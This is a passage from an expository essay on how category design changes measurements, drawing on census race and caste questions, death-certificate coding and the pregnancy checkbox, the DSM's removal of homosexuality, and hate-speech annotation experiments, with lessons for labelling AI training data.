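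NICE published the results, asked for comments and confirmed the change on 27 August 2026. It doesn't expect much effect on patients' access to medicines, partly because companies can lower their prices. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the drug industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) warned that patients could lose access to some medicines that improve quality of life. The association has an obvious interest in higher prices, but both sides could at least base their arguments on an estimate of the change's effects.

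AI developers rarely publish anything comparable when they add or remove a label on an annotation form. They could test whether a new label changes how annotators use the existing ones by randomly assigning half the annotators to the old form, as the sleep researchers did. But health researchers' caution also has a drawback. They had evidence by 2015 that people value hearing and sight separately from the five standard dimensions, and more than a decade later the standard form still doesn't ask about either.

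## Race and caste questions in national censuses

Adding a category to a census can change a government's estimate of a group's size, just as adding a dimension to a health questionnaire can change the value of a treatment. Members of the group have often campaigned for the category. Although race and caste are not values, censuses show what happens when a government gives a whole population a fixed list of answers and keeps revising it for generations.

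The United States has asked about race in every census since 1790, but never in quite the same way. Jensen and Jones trace the changes in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity of the United States*. The first census divided people into free whites, other free people and slaves. The 1850 census added "mulatto" for people of mixed ancestry. The 1890 census added "quadroon" and "octoroon", but officials dropped both afterward because the data were so inaccurate.

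For most of this history, enumerators decided each person's race, usually by looking. In 1930 they had instructions to apply the "one-drop" rule, under which any black ancestry made a person black. In 1960 the census began moving to mailed forms, on which people classified themselves. The race question then measured how people saw themselves rather than how they looked to a stranger. Self-report isn't better for every purpose, because it misses differences in skin tone within a racial category, and studies have found that darker-skinned people have lower wages and worse health than lighter-skinned people in the same category.

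The US census listed "Mexican" as a race in 1930 and then dropped it. In the 1960s activists wanted the census to identify Hispanics as a minority, but many officials and some activists did not want to classify them as a race. The compromise was a separate question about Hispanic origin, which went to a sample of households in 1970 and to everyone in 1980. The 1970 answers included "Central or South American", which Ventura and Flores (2025), in *The “Rise” of Multiracials*, note that some people in the central and southern United States probably ticked by mistake.

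In the 1990s a small movement, led mostly by white mothers of children with black fathers, asked for a "multiracial" box. Civil rights groups feared it would shrink the counts they relied on to prove discrimination. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets the standard for federal race statistics, decided to let people mark one or more races starting in 2000. For civil rights purposes, the government counts someone who marks white and one minority race as a member of that minority, so a person who marks white and black can be multiracial in one table and black in another.

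### Who marks "Some Other Race"

The US census form has five named races and a residual category, "Some Other Race". OMB's standard discourages such a category, but Congress required it in a 2005 spending law so that Hispanics who didn't recognise themselves in the named races would have a box to mark. It is still used mainly by Hispanics. In 2000, 97.4% of those who marked only "Some Other Race" were Hispanic. In 2020, 35% of Hispanics marked it as their only race, another 32% marked it along with another race, and 8% skipped the race question. That year it was the second-largest racial group in the country, with about 50 million people.

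The opposite happened with the fault trees, where people gave far too small a share to "all other problems." Perhaps they didn't think of the missing causes, whereas Hispanics filling in a census form know what is missing from the list.

### The 2015 test

The Census Bureau wanted to know whether a different form would leave fewer people in the residual category. Its 2015 National Content Test divided 36 versions of the form among a sample of 1.2 million addresses, of which 51.9% responded (Jones and Bentley, 2017, *Overview of 2015 National Content Test Analysis Report on Race & Ethnicity*). Some versions kept separate questions about Hispanic origin and race, while others put "Hispanic" in a single list with white, black, Asian and the rest. Half of the versions included a "Middle Eastern or North African" box. The bureau also reinterviewed some respondents to check whether they gave the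 same answers.

The table gives the share of people who chose each category, alone or in combination with other categories, so a column can add up to more than 100%. Because so many households didn't reply, the differences between columns are more informative than the percentages themselves.

| Category | Separate questions | Combined question |
|---|---|---|
| White | 78.6% | 75.2% |
| Hispanic | 11.3% | 12.5% |
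| Black | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Some Other Race | 10.2% | 1.5% |

With the combined question, the residual category almost disappeared, and about 70% of Hispanics marked only "Hispanic". Bentley and Jones (2017) report that 27% of Hispanics had skipped the separate race question on paper forms. Hispanics' answers also matched their later interviews more often when the combined question had detailed checkboxes, and the bureau concluded that this design was best.

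The combined question does seem easier to answer, but it is less clear that its answers are more accurate. About half of Hispanics were counted as white alone under the separate questions, compared with only 19% under the combined question. The separate questions made people name a race after they had said they were Hispanic. The combined question let them stop there, and someone who would call herself white if asked may see no need to add it.

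The "Middle Eastern or North African" box had an even larger effect on the people it was meant for. About 85% of them reported their origins under "White" when the form lacked the box, and nearly 80% used the box when it was offered. Among Iranians, about 80% had written their origin under "White", and 85% moved to the new box.

The forms also differed in the examples printed beside the boxes. Forms without the new box listed Lebanese and Egyptian as examples of "White", and forms with it listed them as examples of "Middle Eastern or North African". The result therefore combines the effect of adding a box with the effect of telling people who belongs in it. The bureau had chosen the nationalities for the new category by collecting 15 organisations' definitions of the region and keeping every country that appeared in more than half. The resulting definition excluded Armenians and Somalis,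 and about 70% of Armenians still answered under "White" and 94% of Somalis under "Black". The bureau took this as support for its definition, although every form had given Somali as an example of "Black".

The race question had no box for Hispanics or Middle Easterners, but only Hispanics chose "Some Other Race" in large numbers. A designer who looked for problems only in that residual category would have noticed the missing Hispanic box but not the missing Middle Eastern one. The second problem emerged in focus groups, where Middle Eastern participants said they didn't see themselves anywhere on the form.

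The bureau also tried asking which "categories" described a person, to avoid the words "race" and "ethnicity". In 40 Spanish-language interviews, some people took *categorías* to mean a ranking by social status, so the bureau kept "race or ethnicity".

### A second test with a different result

Some people worried that the combined question would lead those who are both black and Hispanic to mark only "Hispanic". The 2015 test found no decline in the number who identified as both. But in *New OMB’s Race and Ethnicity Standards Will Affect How Americans Self-Identify*, Flores, Telles and Ventura (2024) randomly assigned 7,350 adults in an online survey to the 2020 questions or to a combined question that OMB had proposed, and the combined question significantly reduced the numbers of Afro-Latinos and indigenous Latinos.

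Flores and his colleagues point out that no version in the 2015 test matched OMB's wording, that the bureau reported 12 combined versions together, and that outsiders can't reanalyse its data. Their survey was far smaller, with 2,400 Hispanics from an online polling company. I would not treat either result as final, but theirs tested a question much closer to the one the government later adopted. They also cite two Pew surveys that show how easily estimates of the Afro-Latino share change. In 2014, 24% of Hispanics identified as Afro-Latino or Afro-Caribbean when the question gave labels such as "Afro-Colombian". In 2021, without those labels, 12% identified as Afro-Latino.

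### How the multiracial population grew by 276%

The 2020 census kept the separate questions because OMB had not changed its standard, yet the multiracial share of the population rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2%. The number of multiracial people grew by 276%, and newspapers reported a multiracial boom.

The census form and the coding of answers had changed, as well as the population. People who ticked "White" or "Black" now had a line on which to write their origins, and the bureau's coders used what they wrote to assign further races. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, give the example of someone who ticked only "White" and wrote "Argentina". The coding rules didn't recognise Argentina as a white origin, so the bureau counted this person as white and "Some Other Race", and therefore as multiracial. It counted a white immigrant from South Africa who wrote down that country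 as white and black.

Starr and Pao call the boom largely a statistical illusion. Their best evidence is that the multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 and over, and by less in every younger group. If more mixed children were being born, or a new generation were describing itself differently, the increase should have been greatest among the young. The Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey had put the multiracial share at only 3.4% in 2019. After the bureau applied the new methods to that survey, the number of Hispanics classed as white alone fell by about two thirds between 2019 and 2021.

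Hispanics accounted for about 70% of the rise of roughly 25 million in the multiracial population, as their count went from 3.0 million to 20.3 million. Ventura and Flores estimate that the changes in processing doubled the multiracial share of the whole population and multiplied the share among Hispanics by seven. They also find real growth, particularly among Asian and black Americans. If their doubling applied exactly to the census, the 2020 figure under the old methods would have been about 5%, still well above the 2.9% recorded in 2010.

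The Census Bureau has defended the new methods as more accurate (*Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs*, 2021). Starr and Pao reply that the bureau confused ancestry with identity. A person can know of a Cherokee great-grandmother, list Cherokee when a form asks for origins, and still think of herself as white. They want the bureau to go back to accepting the races that people mark.

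The old coding didn't always record what people reported either. Suppose someone in 2010 ticked "Korean" and "Some Other Race", and wrote "Costa Rican" beside the second box. The coders ignored the second answer and recorded the person as Asian only. In 2020 they kept both answers. The new rules are closer to what people reported if they ticked two boxes, but the old rules were closer if they ticked one box and mentioned an origin. So part of the increase comes from people whose second answer the bureau used to discard. Starr and Pao couldn't count the two groups because the bureau hasn't released the full responses, so they used a separate survey question on ancestry as a stand-in for what people wrote on the race question.

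The bureau could largely settle the matter by applying the 2010 rules to the 2020 answers and publishing the totals under both sets of rules. The only remaining unknown would be the effect of the new write-in lines, which may have prompted people to mention origins they would otherwise have left out.

### The 2024 standard and its reversal

In March 2024 OMB adopted the combined question, which lists "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African" alongside the existing race categories. The Census Bureau planned to use it in the American Community Survey and then in the 2030 census.

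Neither now looks likely. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that the form for the 2026 census test left out the new categories and that the Trump administration was considering reversing them. By the summer, the bureau had also dropped the new standard from the 2027 American Community Survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. In September, the administration proposed that the 2030 census ask nothing about race or ethnicity, saying that the census "should be colorblind" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

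In mid-November this was still a proposal. Its critics include Paul Starr, the sociologist who also attacked the 2020 recoding. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports his warning that it would leave gaps in national statistics on how racial groups are faring. Calculating rates of death and disease by race, for instance, requires a count of each group. His two positions are consistent, since badly coded answers can be recoded later only if the question was asked and someone kept the original answers. Australia dropped its race question after 1976 but still asks about ancestry, birthplace, language and Indigenous status, which researchers use as substitutes.

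### Ranking castes in India

The 1901 British census of India officially ranked its categories, which the American census does not do. Its commissioner, Herbert Risley, had officials arrange castes by "social precedence" as local opinion supposedly recognised it. When the Khatris, a trading community with roots in Punjab, learned that officials meant to class them with the merchants instead of the warriors, they held a conference, petitioned, and won the higher warrior classification.

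Officials abandoned the ranking for the next census, but many people still believed that the census fixed a caste's standing. The petitions that castes in Bengal submitted in 1911 weighed about 55 kilograms. Many castes asked for a new name that implied a more distinguished descent.

Historians disagree about how the census affected caste. Nicholas Dirks argued in *Castes of Mind* (2001) that colonial rule, with the census as one of its main instruments, made caste the central way of organising Indian society, where it had once been one identity among many. Norbert Peabody replied the same year, in *Cents, Sense, Census*, that Indian rulers had recorded caste before the British did, as when officials in the kingdom of Marwar listed households by caste in the seventeenth century.

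The petitions fit both accounts. Caste rank must have mattered a great deal before the census for people to send 55 kilograms of paper about it. But neighbours had been able to dispute and renegotiate local rank. A single official list for a whole province gave scattered groups a reason to organise under one name and claim one position. I think the census recorded identities that were already strong and made them larger and more rigid, though the petitions alone can't show how much of that would have happened anyway.

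Since 1951, independent India's censuses have counted only the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with a legal claim to reserved jobs and seats, so the last full published caste count is from 1931. A separate survey in 2011 let people name their caste freely and collected about 4.6 million different names, compared with 4,147 castes in 1931. Many of the names were spelling variants, surnames or clan names, and the government never published the caste totals.

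In April 2025 India's government announced that the next census would count every caste. It scheduled house listing for April to September 2026 and the main count of people, including the caste question, for February 2027. Supporters want figures to show whether reserved places match caste groups' shares of the population, and opponents fear that counting castes will entrench them. The result will depend heavily on whether enumerators choose from a list or write down what people say.

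### Changed answers and changed people

A new census form can change a count without changing how people see themselves. The 2015 test assigned forms to households at random, so the form itself explains why Hispanics who got the combined question reported being white less often than those who got the old one.

Over decades, a category may also change how people see themselves. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this feedback a looping effect. "Hispanic" is a plausible American example. In the 1960s, census officials worried that Mexicans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans did not consider themselves one group. The 1980 census asked everyone the question, alongside a media campaign that promoted a shared identity, and by 2015 most people in these groups marked only "Hispanic". However, immigration and politics could have produced the same change, and there was no comparison group that never saw the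 question.

People may also change what they claim. The Khatris knew how they wanted officials to classify them, and their petition is not evidence that they had come to see themselves differently.

Several kinds of evidence can help tell these apart:

- Researchers can give the old form to a random part of the population some years later. If the old answers come back, the new form had changed only how people report. If they don't, people themselves have probably changed, though not necessarily because of the form.
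- They can look at a survey whose question stayed the same. Ventura and Flores did this with the Current Population Survey, which kept its processing rules, and found no sharp rise in multiracial identification. It's a good check, with one weakness. That survey has no "Some Other Race" option, so it couldn't have picked up Hispanics who had begun to see themselves as white and something else.
- They can follow the same people. Anders, Campbell and colleagues, in *Ethnoracial Transformations*, link individuals' 2010 census answers to their answers in later surveys. This can show that individuals gave new answers, as opposed to new people entering the population. If the form changed in the meantime, it can't show why.
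- If a category arrives in some regions earlier than in others, a change in identity should be strongest where people have lived with it longest. It should also show up away from the form, for example in whom people marry or how they describe themselves unprompted.
- To detect claims, researchers can compare an official form that affects benefits with an anonymous survey that doesn't.

Most value surveys take only minutes, so they probably change people's answers rather than their values, and a split-form test can detect that effect. Annotators who apply the same labels for months may learn to see texts in those terms. A simple test would be to ask experienced and new annotators to describe a text in their own words before either group sees the form. If people know that their answers will set the rules for who gets something they need, such as a kidney, some will answer to get the result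 they want, as the Khatris did.

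## Death certificates and psychiatric diagnoses

People can report their own race on a census form, but a doctor or coroner fills in their death certificate. The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Classification of Diseases (ICD) supplies the codes used to turn certificates into statistics. A certificate can list several conditions, but the main statistics count only one of them, the underlying cause of death. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* gives the WHO's definition of the underlying cause as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death or, for accidents and violence, the circumstances that produced the injury.

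### One cause for each death

The standard certificate has two parts. In Part I, the doctor writes the chain of events that led to the death, with the final condition at the top and whatever started the chain on the lowest line. Part II is for conditions that contributed to the death without being part of the chain.

*The freetext matching algorithm* gives an example in which Part I lists aspiration pneumonia, then stroke, then atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Read from the bottom up, this means that the irregular heartbeat led to a stroke, which led to food or fluid getting into the lungs. A coder checks whether the lowest condition could have caused everything above it. Here it could, so the national totals count one death from atrial fibrillation. They don't count the pneumonia or the stroke, and they wouldn't count diabetes if the doctor had listed it in Part II.

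If the doctor had considered the irregular heartbeat a contributing condition and listed it in Part II instead, the same patient would have counted as a stroke death. According to *The COVID‐19 pandemic and cause of death*, the rules also let coders overrule the doctor's chain of causes if it is highly improbable, and disregard vague entries such as senility if the certificate names something more specific.

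Choosing the start of the chain makes sense because, as *The Swedish cause of death register* argues, the most effective way to prevent a death is to prevent whatever set it off. Treating this patient's heartbeat might have spared him the stroke and the pneumonia. Counting each death once also makes the causes add up to the total. But anyone who uses these counts to plan diabetes care will underestimate how many deaths diabetes contributes to. Goldacre, Duncan and colleagues (2004) make this criticism of English statistics in *Trends in mortality for cancers, comparing multiple- and underlying-cause rates*. They add that England changed how it applied one of the selection rules in 1984 and again in 1993, which significantly affected the figures for several cancers, including breast and prostate.

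Researchers can often recover the missing conditions, but only if the doctor wrote them on the certificate. The United States, for example, publishes data files that include every condition listed there.

### The pregnancy checkbox

Death certificates often omitted pregnancy in this way. A maternal death is a death during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy or its management produced or made worse. A doctor might write "heart failure" and not mention that the woman had given birth three weeks earlier. Studies of deaths before 2000 suggested that American statistics missed many maternal deaths.

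The 2003 revision of the standard US certificate therefore added a question about pregnancy. Our World in Data's *The rise in reported maternal mortality rates in the US* (2024) lists the five possible answers: not pregnant within the past year, pregnant at death, pregnant within 42 days of death, pregnant between 43 days and a year before death, and unknown. If a woman aged 10 to 54 died of a medical condition and the certifier ticked that she was pregnant at death or within 42 days of it, an automated system coded the death as maternal, whatever else the certifier wrote.

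Four states had the checkbox in 2003, and the last ones added it by 2017. *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends* (Rossen, Womack and colleagues, 2020) compared maternal death rates just before and after states adopted it. On average, the box added 9.6 recorded maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, roughly doubling the rate. Each state's rate jumped suddenly, but the jumps came in different years, so the national rate seemed to climb steadily. If the recorded rate goes from 10 to 20 in states with half of the country's births and stays at 10 in the rest, the national rate rises to 15 even if no more women are dying.

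The government stopped publishing a national rate after 2007 because of this problem. Rossen and colleagues estimated what the trend from 1999 to 2017 would have been if every state had used the box throughout, or if none had. Neither estimate showed a significant change.

The old form had missed some of the extra deaths, but others were mistakes. In 2013, certifiers recorded 147 women aged 85 or over as having been pregnant within a year of death. The head of Louisiana's review committee says in Michigan Public's *How bad is maternal mortality in the U.S.?* (2024) that her committee commonly finds the pregnancy box ticked for a 70-year-old man. *Causes contributing to the excess maternal mortality risk* cites two studies that put the overreporting from such errors at 21% in four states and 50% in Texas.

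Even a low error rate can greatly inflate the count, because maternal deaths are rare. Suppose 10,000 women die in a year, 50 of them from maternal causes. If certifiers wrongly tick the box on 0.5% of the other certificates, they add about 50 false maternal deaths and double the count. The problem is worst among older women, who give birth less often and die more often of other causes. Among women aged 40 and over, the box multiplied the number of recorded maternal deaths by more than 14. From 2018, government statisticians ignored the box for women aged 45 and over.

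### Two counts of the same deaths

In 2024 K.S. Joseph, an epidemiologist at the University of British Columbia, and his colleagues recalculated the trend without the box, counting a death as maternal only if the certifier had mentioned pregnancy among the causes of death. Rutgers' *CDC Sharply Overestimates Maternal Death Rate, New Study Finds* gives the rates they got with the official method. *Perinatal Epidemiology When Data Are Imperfect* (Zeitlin, 2025) gives the rates from the Joseph team's own method and from a later version that corrects for estimated errors in both directions.

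| Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births | 1999–2002 | 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Official method, with the checkbox where states had it | 9.65 | 23.6 |
| Pregnancy mentioned among the causes of death | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| The same, corrected for estimated errors | 16.7 | 16.1 |

*Good News* (2024), the journal publisher's summary, describes evidence that the pregnancy checkbox was adding false cases. For example, recorded maternal deaths among women with cancer rose 46-fold, though most of those cancers probably had nothing to do with pregnancy. Deaths from direct obstetric causes, such as infection after childbirth, fell.

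The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is responsible for the official figures, replied that the method was known to produce "a substantial undercount". The objection was reasonable, because requiring a written mention of pregnancy brings back the weakness the box was meant to fix. Joseph and his colleagues' own correction raised their rates by more than half.

Rossen and colleagues use a formula that allows for both kinds of error:

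$$\text{true deaths} = \text{recorded deaths} \times \frac{\text{share of recorded deaths that are real}}{\text{share of real deaths that the records catch}}$$

*Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording*, a systematic review, pooled four studies and estimated that records include about 61% of maternal deaths. If that applies to the written causes, and none of them is false, Joseph's 10.4 becomes 10.4/0.61, or about 17. If the checkbox identifies every maternal death, but between 21% and 50% of the deaths it records are false positives, the official 23.6 becomes between 12 and 19. These error rates come from other places and earlier years, so the results are not estimates of the true rate. But two counts that differ by more than a factor of two could easily both be consistent with a rate in the high teens.

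The flat trend is harder to defend than the level because it depends on certifiers having left out pregnancy about equally often in both periods. A doctor who has just ticked a box saying the woman was pregnant may see no need to write it again. If so, Joseph's method would miss more deaths in the later period and could hide a real increase. His team found that deaths identified by the checkbox were much more likely to have only one cause written on the certificate, and took this as a sign of careless certification. The same pattern would also be expected if the checkbox had partly replaced the written mention.

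Later research supports parts of both positions. In *Trends in Maternal, Fetal and Infant Mortality in the United States, 2000-2023*, Park, Bilinski and colleagues compared states that had adopted the box with states that hadn't yet. They estimated that the box accounted for 66% of the increase from 2000 to 2019, but the confidence interval was 14% to 117%, so the box could explain a small part of the rise or all of it. They also found a real spike during the pandemic. When they left out the vague cause-of-death codes that the box affects most, the rate was still 18.9 in 2021, compared with 10.2 in 2022. Joseph's second period averages 2021 with three other years, which makes the spike hard to see.

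The CDC runs a separate surveillance system that covers deaths up to a year after pregnancy. Epidemiologists with obstetric expertise review its death records and any linked birth records (Busacker, Njie and colleagues, 2026, *Differences Between Urban and Rural Counties in Pregnancy-Related Deaths*). According to *Trends in Pregnancy-Related Mortality in the United States*, the system's pregnancy-related mortality rate rose by about 20% a year from 2018 to 2021, then fell by about 18% a year until 2024.

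*Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (Hoyert, 2026) reports that the official rate followed a similar path, rising from 17.4 in 2018 to 32.9 in 2021 and falling to 17.9 in 2024. Part of the recent fall may reflect another change in measurement. CDC's *Maternal Mortality Data* says that the agency began asking states to verify ticked boxes in 2023, and that about 26% of the records states were able to verify in 2024 contained checkbox errors. Many of those women were 45 or older, so the 2018 rule would have corrected their records anyway, but a substantial number were younger. Treating a ticked box as something to verify seems right, since the old form missed real maternal deaths and the new one added false ones when nobody followed up.

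Zeitlin quotes the obstetrician Elliott Main as saying that, by every measure, Black and Native American mothers die at three or more times the rate of the comparison group. The total can also hide changes in particular causes of death. *An Alarming Spike in Ectopic Pregnancy Deaths Was Hiding in Plain Sight* (Philip, November 2026) reported that almost 200 American women died after ectopic pregnancies, which develop outside the womb, between 2020 and 2025. That was nearly twice the number in the previous six years, and leading experts on maternal health hadn't noticed the increase. The checkbox probably doesn't explain it, because it doesn't record what kind of pregnancy the woman had.

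### How homosexuality left the psychiatric manual

The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), published in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The second, in 1968, called it a "sexual deviation". Because the manual already defined it as a disorder, clinicians focused on how to treat it. Some used psychoanalysis, and others tried to condition patients out of their attractions with electric shocks or drugs that caused nausea.

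Psychiatrists' evidence that gay people were troubled came mostly from those who had come for treatment. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published the results of personality tests given to 30 gay men and 30 straight men, none of them in treatment. Expert judges who weren't told which men were gay could not identify them from the tests.

Activists began protesting at the association's annual conventions in 1970, which started a three-year debate in journals and committees. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) attributes the outcome to a comparison of theories that treated homosexuality as pathological with theories that treated it as normal. The association's committee on diagnoses also had to define mental disorder. According to *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, the committee concluded that disorders regularly cause distress or generally impair social functioning, and that homosexuality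 by itself didn't qualify. The board voted to remove the diagnosis on 15 December 1973. According to *The weight of harm*, psychoanalysts objected, so the question went to the members, and 58% of about 10,000 voters supported the board.

Critics have long complained that a scientific body shouldn't settle such questions by a vote. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* agrees that no single discovery prompted the change, though it lists relevant evidence, including Alfred Kinsey's finding that 37% of men had some homosexual experience. But that figure couldn't decide the matter, because many illnesses are common. The psychiatrists needed a standard for what counts as a disorder before they could interpret the evidence, and choosing that standard was partly a value judgment.

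The diagnosis disappeared in stages. The manual first replaced it with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were troubled by their attraction to their own sex or wanted to change it. The 1980 edition called this "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality that conflicts with what the person wants to be. *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* describes this category as part of the consensus-building that accompanied the removal of homosexuality. The association deleted the category in 1987, but marked distress about one's orientation remained an example under "sexual disorder not otherwise specified", a residual category, until 2013. The WHO dropped homosexuality itself from the ICD in 1990 but added its own ego-dystonic diagnosis, which lasted until the next edition took effect in 2022.

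Under the 1968 manual, a gay man who was content and one who was miserable because his family had rejected him both had a disorder, and the clinician asked how to treat their orientation. Under the 1980 manual, the clinician first asked whether they were distressed about their orientation, and only the second man got the diagnosis. This was a great improvement for the first man. But the diagnosis still attributed the second man's misery to his orientation rather than his family's rejection, and it left changing his orientation as an obvious treatment. A straight man who was unhappy about being straight had no equivalent diagnosis.

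### What a category makes visible

*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, studies classification systems, including the International Classification of Diseases. Bowker and Star claim that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another" (quoted in Morville's notes on the book). They think this is unavoidable and not necessarily bad, but they call it an ethical choice and therefore a dangerous one.

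Bowker and Star's claim fits the underlying-cause rule well. The rule counts a death under the first disease in the chain, which helps people who want to prevent that disease but hides the patients of those who treat the later ones. The claim also fits the 1980 diagnosis, which recorded a patient's distress but had no place to record what other people had done to cause it. It is less helpful with the checkbox, because recording an 85-year-old woman as pregnant is a clerical error that benefits no point of view. Bowker and Star explain why someone should ask what a form leaves out, but finding false entries requires an audit.

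### When people respond to their category

Ian Hacking's looping effect, mentioned earlier in connection with the census, applies to people but not to things like quarks, which behave the same way whatever physicists call them. People can learn how experts classify them, and may then change how they behave or think of themselves. If the experts' description no longer fits, the experts revise it, and people respond to the new version.

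The doctors who fill in a death certificate can respond to it, for instance by ticking the pregnancy box instead of writing about the pregnancy, but this changes only their reports, because the women they describe are dead and can't respond.

Homosexuality is a much better example. Gay people organised against the diagnosis, and in 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, addressed the association's convention in a mask because he feared for his career. This half of the loop, in which the people classified change the classification, is well documented. It is harder to show that the diagnosis changed gay people. Some surely came to think of themselves as ill and sought treatment, which gave psychiatrists more unhappy patients to write about. But religion and the law had condemned homosexuality long before psychiatry did, so much of the shame gay people felt would probably have existed without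 the diagnosis.

### A fact to be right about

A woman either was or wasn't pregnant when she died, so the pregnancy box on her death certificate can be shown to be wrong. Investigators can look for a birth record or call her doctor, and then count how often the box was wrong. Other parts of classifying a maternal death are less clear-cut. Whether pregnancy made a cancer worse depends on what would have happened without the pregnancy, and the evidence may never settle that. Whether to count deaths for 42 days or a year after pregnancy ends is a convention, and the CDC's two systems use different ones.

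A value judgment may have no such fact to match. Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts, but there is no record of them to check a judgment against.

Alignment datasets contain both kinds of label. If annotators mark responses that give a wrong date, an auditor can check a sample and estimate how many wrong dates they missed and how many correct dates they marked as wrong. If annotators mark responses as harmful, an auditor can check whether they followed the definition of harm, but no audit can show that the definition was right. Somebody has to argue for the definition, as the psychiatrists' committee did for its definition of a disorder, and publish it so that other people can object.

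## Labelling hate speech and offensive language

Online platforms train AI systems to find hate speech, using examples that annotators have labelled. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layout of the labelling form changes the labels, and whether that change affects a model trained on them.

The researchers chose 3,000 English-language tweets and recruited 917 annotators in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then labelled up to 50 tweets. A tweet could get either label, both or neither. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task, and in each version three people labelled every tweet.

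| How the labels appeared | Tweets labelled hate speech | Tweets labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

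The researchers deliberately picked many disputed tweets, so these figures don't show how much of Twitter was hateful. But every version used the same tweets and definitions, and the share labelled as hate speech was still a quarter higher in the fourth version than in the first.

When annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they also called more tweets offensive if that label came first (59.0%) than if it came second (54.4%). They may have been tired by the second round. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that annotators became less likely to apply either label as the task went on, but the effect was small, so fatigue may not explain the whole gap.

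### Why a second label changes the first

An annotator may see a tweet that calls somebody's ex-boyfriend a crude name. If the only question is whether the tweet is hateful, the annotator must either label it hate speech or pass it without objection. Adding an "offensive" label lets the annotator object to the language without calling it hate. This separates out milder cases that would otherwise be marked as hate speech or passed.

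The tweets originally came from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), in which workers sorted about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. All of the tweets contained words that internet users had identified as hate speech. By majority vote, the workers labelled only 5% of the tweets hate speech and 76% offensive. Without the offensive category, they would probably have labelled some of that 76% hate speech.

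In the 2023 experiment, annotators labelled less content as hate speech when the two labels were presented closer together. The share was 32% to 34% when they applied the labels in separate rounds, 28% to 30% when the labels were on consecutive screens, and 27% when both were on the same screen. One would expect this if annotators used "offensive" for milder cases that they would otherwise have labelled hate speech.

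But the shared screen also produced the lowest share of tweets labelled offensive, whereas moving milder cases from hate speech to offensive language should have raised that share. Kern and colleagues suggest that some people ticked one label and stopped, much as people skim tick-all lists in surveys. Seeing both labels at once may also have made people exaggerate the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

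The definitions may also have contributed. The instructions defined offensive language as highly offensive language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", yet they gave an example of a tweet that contained both. Someone who took the definition literally would never tick both boxes, and annotators may be more likely to read it that way when the boxes are side by side. To test more cleanly whether the offensive language option draws labels away from hate speech, a study could give some annotators only the hate speech question and never mention offensive language.

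An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers shows how assigning one label can keep annotators from being asked about another. In *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 annotators labelled 20 tweets. Some chose the best of three categories. Others answered up to two yes-or-no questions, with the second depending on their answer to the first. If hate speech came first, only people who said no were asked about offensive language. If offensive language came first, only people who said yes were asked about hate speech.

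Kern and colleagues found that annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech and 35.4% as offensive when hate speech came first, compared with 39.3% and 33.8% when offensive language came first. The share with either label fell from 82.0% to 73.1%. This may be partly because annotators who found a politely worded tweet hateful but not offensive could not say so in the second version.

The order of the tweets had an even larger effect. Annotators called a middling group of tweets hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder ones, but only 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. These were preliminary results from a small set of tweets.

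### From the labels to a trained model

Kern and colleagues then used the labels to train BERT, an early language model. They trained a separate model on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets, and tested every model on each version's labels for the other 750. They repeated the training ten times and averaged the results.

For offensive language, models trained on the shared-screen labels scored lowest regardless of which version the test labels came from. Their average balanced accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of offensive tweets and the share of inoffensive tweets that a model labels correctly, so guessing scores 50%.) For hate speech, models scored between 68% and 71% whichever version they were trained on.

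Models did not do better when the training and test labels came from the same version. This is a little surprising, because a model that had learned one version's standard should match that version best. However, balanced accuracy is not very sensitive to a change in standard, because a model that flags more tweets catches more offensive ones but also wrongly flags more inoffensive ones, and the two effects partly cancel out.

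The models' predictions are more informative. On offensive language, the four models trained on separate-screen labels agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.86 to 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the shared-screen model was only 0.68 to 0.75, so the form's layout did affect what the model learned about offensive language. On hate speech, all the scores were between 0.75 and 0.84, and the shared-screen model didn't stand out.

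This is direct evidence that a labelling form can influence a trained model, but the model was small. BERT has about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. BERT was also trained here to apply labels, whereas a chatbot learns from a reward model that scores whole responses. More training data or a larger model might weaken the effect, but more labels from the same form would not remove a bias that most of its annotators share.

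### Asking for a belief or giving a rule

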